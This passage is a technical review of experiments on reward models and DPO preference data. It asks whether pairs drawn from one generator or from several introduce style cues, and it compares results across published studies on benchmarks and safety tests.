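| DeBERTa (older) | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

For each reward model, the mean absolute correlation across all ten models is between 0.08 and 0.12. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in reward ranks associated with the style measure. Fein and colleagues put this share at about 1% on average and 4 to 16% for individual models. The largest correlation they list, 0.37, corresponds to 14%.

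They don't describe any control for response quality, and one seems necessary because all five reward models, including the two built on Llama, give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen-like text may simply have been better than the average response in this sample, which included output from weak generators. But quality can't easily explain why the reward models disagree about other text. How typical a response is of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.16 with the DeBERTa model's scores and −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's, on the same responses, so at least one of these two reward models must be responding to something other than quality.

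The results show little sign that reward models favor text typical of their own base model. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which is based on Qwen3-8B, has a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style, no higher than any of the other four.

### Small correlations under optimization

A style measure that explains only one percent of the variance in reward can still affect which responses are selected, because the effect of optimization depends on the correlation itself and not on its square. Suppose the reward and the style measure are normally distributed over a policy's responses to a prompt, with correlation ρ. In best-of-64 sampling, the policy writes 64 responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. That response's reward is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so its style measure is on average 2.34ρ standard deviations above the mean. This is 0.23 standard deviations at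 ρ = 0.1 and 0.87 at ρ = 0.37, which is around the 81st percentile of the policy's ordinary output.

Reinforcement learning can shift style further. With a KL penalty, the best policy's average style moves by ρ·σ/β standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between reward and style, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Halving β doubles the shift. When σ/β = 5, a correlation of 0.1 moves the style by half a standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.37 moves it by nearly two.

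Fein and colleagues ran best-of-64 sampling for length, where the correlations are similar in size to those for style, but they didn't optimize anything against the style bias. On grade-school math problems, the DeBERTa model's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with length among responses to the same question. Removing the length signal from its internal activations raised the accuracy of its picks from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models had correlations of at most 0.03 in either direction, and the same correction changed their accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. If style affects sampling as length does, an average style correlation of 0.1 would probably do little damage in best-of-64 sampling, but the largest correlations could matter.

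The comparison has a weakness, because the style correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas a policy's responses compete with others to the same prompt. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the average correlation for length was 0.32 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. The style correlations might shrink in the same way, but the pooled figures aren't enough to tell. If they don't shrink, a simple correction still might not help. Fein and colleagues argue that model style is too entangled with content for the single-direction fix that worked for length.

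### A lean toward the base model

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. In a separate experiment, the researchers had reward models based on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. They compared how highly different reward models ranked the same language model's responses, much as Awuni and colleagues did with AI judges, so response quality was the same on both sides of each comparison. Reward models based on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Tülu.

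Malik and colleagues call the lean slight, but it was statistically significant and persisted when they compared only reward models trained on the same preference data. Training on the Tülu preference mix, which includes responses from a Tülu model, also increased the preference for Tülu's responses. The lean therefore came partly from the base model and partly from the preference pairs.

In their training experiments, a reward model with such a lean worked well for training a policy from its own lineage, contrary to what one might expect. They trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, an early version of Tülu 3, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table leaves out three reward models with poor accuracy.

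| Reward models | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Score with best-of-16 sampling | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tülu, with Tülu data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two based on Tülu, without Tülu data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The two score columns use different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column. The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and the best at choosing among 16 responses from the Tülu policy, but the policies trained with them were the weakest. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, so the mismatch between them arose entirely in later training. Trying a second KL penalty setting didn't close the gap in policy performance.

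Fein and colleagues suggest that style sensitivity may be part of the reason for the gap. A simple preference for familiar text is unlikely to explain it, because the Llama-based reward models could evidently distinguish good Tülu responses from bad ones in the best-of-16 results. The problem appeared only when the policy could change its writing to suit the reward model. A Llama-based reward model may then have moved the policy toward text that scored well without being better. A Tülu-based one may have had less of this effect because the policy already wrote in the style it favored, and a bonus that every response receives equally cancels out. Malik and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, and three reward models from one mismatched lineage are a small sample.

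### Why same-generator pairs leave the lean in place

Choosing pairs carefully can't prevent a bias toward one generator that comes from the base model, because that bias exists before the reward model sees any preference data. Training on the pairs would have to remove it. But as in the toy model, a fixed bonus for one generator's responses cancels out of every same-generator pair, so changing the bonus wouldn't reduce the loss on those pairs.

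Style is a matter of degree in real responses, so same-generator pairs can still affect how much the reward model relies on it. One of two Gemma responses will be slightly more Llama-like than the other. If that difference is unrelated to which response is preferred, training should weaken the reward model's reliance on the features behind it. But two Gemma responses probably differ far less in these features than a typical Llama response differs from a typical Gemma one, so the correction has to generalize from small differences to large ones.

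The RewardBench 2 experiments give another reason to doubt that same-generator pairs would remove a reward model's lean toward its base model. The Tülu preference mix contains about 270,000 pairs with responses from a wide pool of models, so it offers many direct comparisons between sources, yet the lean remained after training on it. Same-generator pairs contain no such comparisons and should do less to remove it. But they also wouldn't teach the reward model that one family's responses usually win, which may be how some mixed data adds to a lean. They are therefore better suited to preventing a new source preference than to removing an existing one.

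### Cues in the tests themselves

The test pairs used in audits and benchmarks can also contain cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a program that searches for them. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as having more than a certain number of list items, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The program then tests whether each pattern predicts the label and keeps those that also predict it on a separate part of the data.

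They ran it on the six parts of RewardBench 2. In the part on factual accuracy, markdown headers helped predict the label. In the part on staying on topic, length and formatting were associated with rejection. Even in Ties, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as label-neutral, length predicted the label with an odds ratio of 2. That description is too strong. The questions in Ties have several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, but Ties also includes wrong answers, which can differ in length from the right ones.

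The part on following precise instructions was the only one where no candidate pattern survived, out of 95. It is also the part for which Malik and colleagues took all four responses to a prompt from one model, so that general quality wouldn't interfere with whether a response obeyed the instruction. This fits the idea that same-generator data has fewer surface cues. But this part has only 160 prompts, which makes weak cues hard to detect. Its labels also come from a program that checks a different constraint from prompt to prompt, so no single pattern could be expected to predict them.

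For the factual questions, Malik and colleagues tried drawing all four responses from one model and drawing them from several. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85, so mixing generators didn't much change which reward models looked best. How the wrong answers were produced mattered more, because reward models spotted errors more easily when a generator had been told to make them than when it had made them naturally.

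A reward model doesn't necessarily rely on a cue in its training data, even one as strong as generator identity in the IsoVRBench study of video preferences, which alone predicts 74 to 78% of the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava found an example of this in classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10 in the training data. They edited the pattern out of individual examples while keeping the meaning, then measured the change in predictions. Neither of the two classifiers relied on it. Three other patterns affected one classifier but not the other, although both had trained on the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run this editing test on a reward model.

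## Policy-training experiments that vary where the responses come from

Most experiments on response sources train a policy directly with DPO, without a separate reward model. Researchers build several sets of preference pairs for the same prompts, some with responses from one generator and some from several, and compare the resulting policies on chat benchmarks or safety tests.

Changing the source of the responses usually changes other things too, such as the labeling method, the number of responses per prompt and how much the text differs from what the policy would write. Each of these can affect the result even if mixing generators does no harm in itself.

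### Self-generated pairs and harmful requests

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 example responses, half of them about safety, and then trained it with DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts. They repeated the DPO stage for each of seven sources of pairs.

The test used 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of responses rated 5.

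| Preferred and rejected responses | Who or what set the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of six policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | Reward model | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Both from a pool of six similar-sized models | Reward model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Both from a pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Both from the original safety dataset | People | 0.27 | 0.26 |
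| Larger open model over the policy | Source-fixed | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o over the policy | Source-fixed | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Dataset's preferred response over the policy | Source-fixed | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Self-generated pairs led to the lowest rate for all six policies. With only 100 requests, the difference between 0.16 and 0.26 for one policy could be chance, but the same ordering across all six probably isn't. The gap between self-generated and source-fixed pairs is much larger.

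The labeling method explains the results in the table better than the number of generators does. The mean is below 0.30 wherever a reward model or a person compared the responses and above 0.50 wherever the label was source-fixed. The pool of eleven models even did better on average than the pool of six.

The two kinds of pairs built from the safety dataset are especially informative because they have the same preferred responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected response with the policy's own raised the mean attack success rate from 0.26 to 0.57. This increase is consistent with shortcut learning, since recognizing the policy's writing is now enough to predict every label. But nobody checked that the policy's response was worse. The policies had already been through safety training, so some of the rejected responses were presumably good refusals, and DPO would have made such refusals less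 likely. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that would help separate these explanations, in which a reward model labels the pairs of GPT-4o and policy responses, but their full table of safety results has no row for it.

They give two reasons to suspect a shortcut. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were always preferred, but it declined slowly with self-generated pairs. They also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Its scores for the two groups hardly overlapped on the GPT-4o pairs but overlapped considerably on the self-generated pairs.

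Across all six policies, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that very separable pairs let the policy rely on style, while barely separable pairs may differ too little in safety or be labeled inconsistently. This is plausible, but high separability doesn't necessarily indicate a superficial cue, because a linear classifier may also easily tell a refusal from a harmful answer, and the policy should learn that distinction. In the most separable datasets, the source of a response also determined its label, so these results can't isolate the effect of separability.

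Removing the obvious cues didn't help. Wang and colleagues tried three controls on pairs that set the dataset's preferred response against the policy's own. Without controls, the attack success rate was 0.51. Matching the average lengths of the two sides gave 0.49. Stripping list symbols, speaker labels and similar formatting gave 0.60. Keeping only pairs whose responses GPT-4 had rated equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53. With 100 requests, all three changes could be noise, but a control that removed most of the problem would have lowered the rate clearly. The cause may be a subtler feature of each source's style or the unchecked labels, which none of the controls corrected.

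The ranking of the best datasets also depends on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which searches for standard refusal phrases. By that measure, the pool of eleven models gave the lowest attack success rate for five policies and tied with self-generated pairs for the sixth. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, since a policy can refuse in unusual words. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to give much weight to the gap between self-generated pairs and the eleven-model pool.

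The results hardly support the abstract's claim that data from several models improves performance on general tasks. In a separate set of runs with general-purpose prompts, each policy's average over five benchmarks varied by at most 0.02 between data sources, and self-generated pairs did about as well as the rest. The only consistent difference was on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Training on pairs in which GPT-4o's response was always preferred gave TruthfulQA scores 0.04 to 0.11 higher than training on self-generated pairs, but lower scores on other benchmarks largely offset this.

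### Same-generator pairs that the policy didn't write

*More is Less* can't separate the effect of same-generator pairs from that of on-policy ones, but Huang and Goyal tested the two separately. Their idea was that a pair teaches more when quality makes up a larger share of the total difference between its responses. They measure this with the Distance Calibrated Reward Margin:

DCRM = (σ(r_Δ) − ½) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1).

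Here r_Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, according to the reward model ArmoRM. The edit distance e_Δ counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between the log probabilities that the untrained policy gives the two responses. A pair scores high if a small change in the text makes a large difference to its reward. Edit distance tends to grow with length, so the measure also favors short responses, regardless of their style.

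Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and other models using 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which measure how often an AI judge prefers the policy's response to GPT-4's, adjusted for response length.

| Training pairs | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.57 | 14.15 |
| Policy only | 22.36 | 22.80 |
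| Llama-3-8B only | 19.59 | 27.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B only | 15.89 | 24.57 |
| Mistral-7B only | 15.49 | 19.43 |
| Gemma and Mistral, one sample each | 14.13 | 20.01 |
| Gemma and Mistral, best pair from more samples | 16.20 | 21.72 |
| Gemma always preferred to Mistral | 13.26 | 10.31 or 17.79 |

LLaMA-2 did better with every kind of same-generator pair than with ordinary mixed pairs. LLaMA-3.2 scored 0.6 points lower on AlpacaEval with Mistral-only pairs than with mixed ones. That difference is well within sampling error for the benchmark's 805 prompts, but the result provides no evidence that using a single source helped.

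This comparison also favored the same-generator pairs. For those, Huang and Goyal drew five responses and kept the ones with the highest and lowest rewards, while each mixed pair had only one sample from each model. Keeping the extremes roughly doubles the expected difference in quality within a pair, which may explain part of the advantage.

In an appendix, they applied the same kind of selection to the mixed pairs, choosing the Gemma and Mistral responses with the largest reward margin. Win rates rose to 16.20 and 21.72. The mixed pairs beat Mistral-only pairs for both policies, and were slightly ahead of Gemma-only pairs for LLaMA-2 but behind them for LLaMA-3.2. If anything, this version favors the mixed pairs, because they draw on two sets of responses. But the results suggest that which models wrote the responses matters more than whether one model wrote both.

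The Llama-3-8B results show the difference between same-generator and on-policy data most clearly. Pairs generated by Llama-3-8B raised LLaMA-3.2-1B to 27.81, five points higher than LLaMA-3.2-1B's own pairs did. For the older LLaMA-2, the policy's own pairs worked best. A policy's own pairs are therefore not always the best training data for it, especially when the policy is small and a much stronger related model is available.

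The last row of the table shows the effect of the labeling method alone, because it uses the same texts as the mixed pairs with one sample each. Always preferring Gemma reverses the reward model's label in about 30% of these pairs. For LLaMA-2, this lowered the win rate by less than a point. For LLaMA-3.2, Huang and Goyal's main table gives a win rate of 10.31, which is below the untrained policy, but a fuller table in the appendix gives 17.79 and assigns 10.31 to a different dataset. Whichever figure is right, the fixed labels did worse than the reward model's labels.

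The policies also seem to have learned less useful behavior from the fixed labels. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between each policy's responses before and after training. For LLaMA-3.2, 34% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as correctness when the policy was trained on the reward model's labels, compared with 23% for the fixed labels. The texts were identical in both cases, so the mixture of generators can't explain the drop.

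DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate across datasets and policies, only slightly stronger than the −0.55 for the difference in log probability alone. Selecting pairs by DCRM was more useful in practice, raising the mixed pairs' result for LLaMA-3.2 to 24.53, almost the same as the 24.77 from the policy's own responses with the same selection. For LLaMA-2, the policy's own responses stayed well ahead, at 22.41 to 16.82.

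### Pairs from a much stronger model

Same-generator pairs can also come from a model much stronger than the policy. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy's own pairs with pairs written entirely by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Both datasets used five responses per prompt, from which ArmoRM picked the best and worst. The datasets therefore match in labeling method and sample count, but differ in response quality and in how likely the policy is to write such text.

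They measure the latter with a consistency weight,

w = exp( average over tokens of log( π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ) ),

where π(y_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the actual next token, and the sum runs over every token v that could have come next. Dividing by this sum adjusts for how certain the policy is at that point. The policy's own responses usually have a weight above 0.9, while responses from other models are usually below 0.6.

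The first policy was a Mistral model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Training on Qwen's pairs gave it a clearly higher AlpacaEval win rate than training on its own pairs. The order changed for models that had already had full chat training.

| Policy | Before DPO | Qwen2.5-72B's pairs | Policy's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 |

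The advantage of on-policy pairs is small compared with the total gain. Llama gained 25.5 points from its own pairs and 24.3 from Qwen's. The smaller Gemma-2-2B-it scored about the same with both datasets, 50.4 with its own pairs and 50.7 with Qwen's. The choice of outside generator mattered more. With pairs from Athene-70B, another strong model, Gemma-2-9B-it reached only 57.2, eleven points below its score with its own pairs. Athene's responses may have been harder for Gemma to learn from, but some other feature of the data could also be the cause.

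Wang, Li and colleagues then combined the two sources within each response, with Qwen writing the first two to eight tokens and the policy writing the rest. Both responses in a pair were made this way, so the combination of models couldn't predict the label. The method brought Llama to 50.6 and Gemma to 71.9. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because they tuned the learning rate and the length of the opening for their own method but used settings from earlier work for the on-policy baseline.

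They also had Gemma rewrite Qwen's responses in its own words. That raised the consistency weight from 0.54 to 0.68 and the win rate from 65.8 to 68.4, the same as with Gemma's own pairs. In this case, rewriting made up for the disadvantage of Qwen's text but didn't produce a better policy than on-policy data did.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found a larger advantage for on-policy data. Pairs written by the 3-billion-parameter model aya-3B improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, whereas EuroLLM's own pairs improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the data rather than to the data's quality. But aya-3B is also much smaller than the policy, and Wang, Li and colleagues' results show that a strong outside generator can give different results.

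### Source-fixed labels that worked

Source-fixed labels performed worst in both *More is Less* and Huang and Goyal's experiments, but Geng, Ivison and colleagues matched Tülu 3 with them in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on roughly 265,000 pairs in which Qwen2.5-3B's response was always labeled as better than Qwen2.5-1.5B's. This raised its average score from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own preference data, which GPT-4o had labeled.

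They then had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. Its labels matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time, and the policy trained on them scored 62.9, so comparing the responses brought no benefit over labeling by size here. GPT-4o's labels even gave a worse result on AlpacaEval. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's bias toward longer responses caused this, because the resulting policy wrote about 200 more characters per response.

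In a smaller experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2. The effects are small, but the drop suggests that the direction of the quality gap mattered and that the gain wasn't just a general effect of DPO.

Several differences could explain why fixed labels worked here but not for Huang and Goyal. Both Qwen models belong to one family, so their styles may differ less than Gemma's and Mistral's. The labels were probably also more accurate, since GPT-4o agreed with about 80% of them, while ArmoRM preferred Gemma's response in only about 70% of Huang and Goyal's pairs. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, like the Mistral policy that benefited from Qwen2.5-72B's pairs, had not had any preference training. No experiment has varied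 these factors one at a time.

Geng and colleagues also proved a result about when two weak models can improve a stronger one. They treat each model as a linear classifier and measure its strength by α, the cosine of the angle between its weights and the ideal weights. Training moves the policy's weights along the difference between the two generators' weights, so errors that the generators share cancel out. The policy starts to improve if

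(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · ⟨e_0, e_c − e_r⟩,

where the subscripts c, r and 0 stand for the preferred generator, the rejected generator and the policy. Each e is the part of a model's normalized weights that points away from the ideal, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The left side is the useful signal from the quality gap. The right side is large when the generators differ in a way that matches the policy's existing errors.

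If the errors are random and the classifiers have thousands of weights, the right side is usually close to zero. For example, suppose the policy is 80% accurate and the generators are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such generator pairs improve the policy. But a house style is a systematic difference. If the policy already overuses bullets and the preferred generator uses more of them than the rejected one, the right side grows.

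In another experiment, Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can greatly amplify a small but consistent surface difference between preferred and rejected responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headers per response. After training on pairs in which the preferred response had three headers and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, making almost every word a header. When both responses in each pair had three headers, the average after training was 6.1, almost unchanged.

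Labeling pairs by which model wrote each response can also fail. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Gains grew with the quality gap between the paired models until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than before training. The probability of both responses fell during those runs, so the policy may have been unlearning good behavior, since both models were much stronger than it was.

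*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, with two models trained for web search. Always preferring the 7-billion-parameter model's response to the 3-billion-parameter model's didn't improve a stronger policy. The paper also compared size-based labels with known correct answers. When exactly one response in a pair was correct, the larger model had written it 85 to 89% of the time in search tasks, but only about two-thirds of the time in reasoning tasks. In most pairs both responses were wrong, so the comparison couldn't show whether the label was right.

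Safety may also be a weak point. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the Qwen pairs and to 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 preference data. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the labels favored the less safe model, which is a labeling error rather than a shortcut based on style. Refusals of plainly unsafe requests hardly changed, unlike in *More is Less*, but both studies found that safety can get worse while general benchmark scores look fine.

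### Gains that don't depend on correct labels

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared source-fixed pairs with same-generator pairs for mathematical reasoning. In one dataset, the preferred reasoning always came from s1-7B and the rejected reasoning from the smaller s1-3B. In the other, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses, and an answer check ensured that the preferred one was correct and the rejected one wrong. Training Nemotron-8B with DPO on either dataset improved its performance on math problems by a similar amount.

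A further experiment by Lee and colleagues makes it harder to conclude that the source of the pairs hardly matters. Nemotron-4B wrote all the responses, and the pairs covered every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1 on math before training on these pairs and between 71.9 and 73.0 afterwards. It improved even when trained to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The preferred responses may still have had better reasoning in some pairs, but some of the gain may have had little to do with the labels. A small improvement over the untrained policy is therefore weak evidence that the pairs taught it to recognize quality.

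The capability gap between generators mattered more outside mathematics. When Lee and colleagues always generated the rejected responses with s1-3B but used increasingly capable models for the preferred ones, math scores rose little, while science and coding scores improved steadily. Same-generator pairs can't widen this gap, which is a drawback if the aim is broad improvement.

### What each comparison leaves open

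The experiments control for different things, so their results can't simply be added up as votes for or against same-generator pairs.

| Comparison | Labeling method | Samples per prompt | Distance from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *More is Less*, policy's own pairs against GPT-4o over the policy | Differs | Differs | Differs for the preferred response |
| *More is Less*, policy's own pairs against pools | Same | May differ | Differs |
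| Huang and Goyal, policy's own pairs against mixed pairs | Same | Five against one per generator | Differs |
| Huang and Goyal, Gemma-only or Mistral-only pairs against reselected mixed pairs | Same | Similar per generator | Similar |
| Huang and Goyal, reward-model labels against fixed labels | Differs | Same | Same |
| *InCo-DPO*, policy's own pairs against Qwen's pairs | Same | Same | Differs, along with quality |
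| Geng and colleagues, size-based labels against GPT-4o's | Differs | Same | Same |

Only Huang and Goyal's comparison with reselected mixed pairs comes close to varying just the number of generators, and it shows no consistent advantage for same-generator pairs. The evidence for on-policy pairs is stronger, at least for policies that have already had chat training, although a strong outside generator can do nearly as well or better. The two direct tests of labeling gave conflicting results. Fixed labels did harm with Gemma and Mistral but not with two Qwen models.

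A cleaner experiment would take two outside generators of similar quality, draw the same number of responses from each, and use one labeling method. It would then train the same policy on same-generator and mixed pairs with equal reward margins. It should also include safety tests, because source-fixed pairs caused the largest harm there and the general benchmarks didn't show it.

### Why a separate reward model may behave differently

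A result for DPO may not hold for a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward model consistently did worse than an explicit one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each model computes its score.

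An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, its internal representation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Suppose that training changes only the weights of this sum. After one step on a pair, the score of a new response y changes in proportion to

⟨h(y), h(y+) − h(y−)⟩.

The exact words affect the score only through h, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gets a similar change in score. DPO's implicit reward is instead built from the probabilities of individual tokens, so raising the probability of one wording can leave a paraphrase unaffected or even make it less likely.

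Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

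The explicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback were also more accurate than the implicit ones on test responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. The implicit models did equally well or better on new subjects, such as mathematics or code. So DPO may be more vulnerable to phrases a generator uses often, and source-fixed pairs may harm a DPO policy more than they would harm a separate reward model. An explicit reward model is vulnerable too, since its internal representation can encode style as well as meaning.

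The advantage of on-policy pairs may not carry over to reward models either. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the training responses, so it matters how likely the policy was to write them. A reward model only scores responses, so it needs training pairs that resemble the responses it will later score. During reinforcement learning, those come from a policy that keeps changing.

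## Reward models trained and tested on pairs from one generator

Few experiments with separate reward models test whether the training data should come from the policy itself or can come from any other single generator. Single-generator pairs are more common in reward model benchmarks.

### A judge trained on three different generators

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used a language model judge, built on Qwen3-32B, as the reward model. The judge takes a math problem and one response, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. They sampled 16 responses per problem from one generator and had the larger GPT-OSS-120B label each one correct or incorrect. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label.

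They trained three versions of this judge, each on a different generator's responses, and used each version's verdicts to train the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the policy's scores on five math contests.

| Judge | AIME24 | AIME25 | BRUMO25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 45.22 | 36.20 | 49.78 | 23.30 | 21.44 | 35.20 |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 54.38 | 43.53 | 53.76 | 26.70 | 31.02 | 41.88 |
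| Trained on Llama-3.1-8B's responses | 57.09 | 44.37 | 48.96 | 26.87 | 28.12 | 41.08 |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's responses | 54.99 | 45.82 | 50.00 | 23.55 | 27.71 | 40.41 |
| Trained on the policy's responses | 57.91 | 44.17 | 54.16 | 33.30 | 27.50 | 43.41 |

All three judges became more accurate on held-out responses from the generator they had trained on. But only the on-policy judge produced a better policy than the untrained judge did, and the difference was small: a gain of 8.2 points compared with 6.7.

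The on-policy judge's advantage over the untrained judge also comes almost entirely from one contest, HMMT24. Without it, the averages are 45.9 and 45.7. The HMMT24 scores look odd, because 26.70 and 33.30 are what a policy would get by solving 8 and 10 of 30 problems in a single attempt, but the reported scores are supposed to be averages over 16 attempts. If they do come from single attempts, the on-policy judge's lead there is two problems. Its lead over the two off-policy judges holds up slightly better without HMMT24, at 1.3 points, but most of that comes from BRUMO25. Aggarwal and colleagues give no figures for variation between training runs, so chance could explain a difference of this size.

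They attribute the off-policy judges' results to poor generalization from one generator's responses to another's, but they don't report how accurately those judges grade Qwen3-1.7B's responses, which would test this directly. The results may instead reflect that a judge learns most from examples of medium difficulty, whoever wrote them. Llama's responses were the easiest to grade and Qwen3-8B's the hardest, with the policy's own in between. The judge trained on responses from Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the policy's model family, did no better than the one trained on Llama's.

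On-policy data alone wasn't enough. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own responses, the resulting policy averaged 37.8, compared with 38.8 when Qwen3-1.7B judged without that training. The judge apparently has to be more capable than the policy for this training to help.

Each of these judges learned to grade single responses from only one generator, so the source couldn't predict the label in any version. The experiment compares three single-generator datasets and doesn't test what mixing them would do.

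### Does the judge have to know the policy?

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the policy's drift during training by retraining the reward model every few policy updates, giving more weight to the training responses that the current policy has become more likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chat, which supports the idea that it does harm to train a reward model on responses unlike the policy's own.

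The correction requires the probability that the original generator assigned to each training response. This is easy to compute if one known model wrote all the responses, but it may be impossible if they come from many sources, some of them closed. Same-generator data therefore has a practical advantage unrelated to provenance cues.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by contrast, shows that a judge can stay accurate on average when the policy is unfamiliar and changing. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct. These probabilities had been calibrated, or adjusted to match observed accuracy, without any answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy being trained. Across 25,600 of its answers during training, the average reward stayed only 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. An accurate average doesn't guarantee that the judge ranks individual answers well.

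In the same study, 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training contained only right answers or only wrong ones. The policy can learn almost nothing from such groups, however good the judge is, which is one reason policy scores are an insensitive way to compare judges.

### West-of-N and the first scorer's mistakes

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier method of making on-policy pairs for conventional reward models. It first trained a scorer on human preference pairs. For each new prompt, it drew 64 responses from the policy and ran a knockout tournament to pick the best and worst according to the scorer. It then trained a reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and the human ones.

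The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with 11-billion-parameter models. The win rate measures how often the reward model's pick from 64 responses beats a single ordinary response, as judged by a separate preference model.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on human pairs | Win rate of its picks |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two policy samples, ranked by the scorer | 70.2% | 85.0% |
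| Plus the best sample and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and worst samples | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The second row shows that on-policy pairs aren't always useful. With only two samples, many pairs are close in quality, and the scorer often misranks them. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of 64 samples widens the gap in quality and makes the labels more reliable.

Some results still suggest an on-policy benefit. Adding pairs of the best sample and a random one lowered accuracy on human pairs but improved the reward model's picks from the policy's output. Keeping only the pairs that the policy was most likely to write led to smaller gains in accuracy but better picks. The policy didn't write the human test pairs, so accuracy on them is an imperfect guide to how well the reward model will judge the policy's output.

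Part of the gain may have come from a better teacher. The scorer compared two responses side by side, which is easier than scoring each separately. It was 72.5% accurate on the human pairs, the same as the final reward model.

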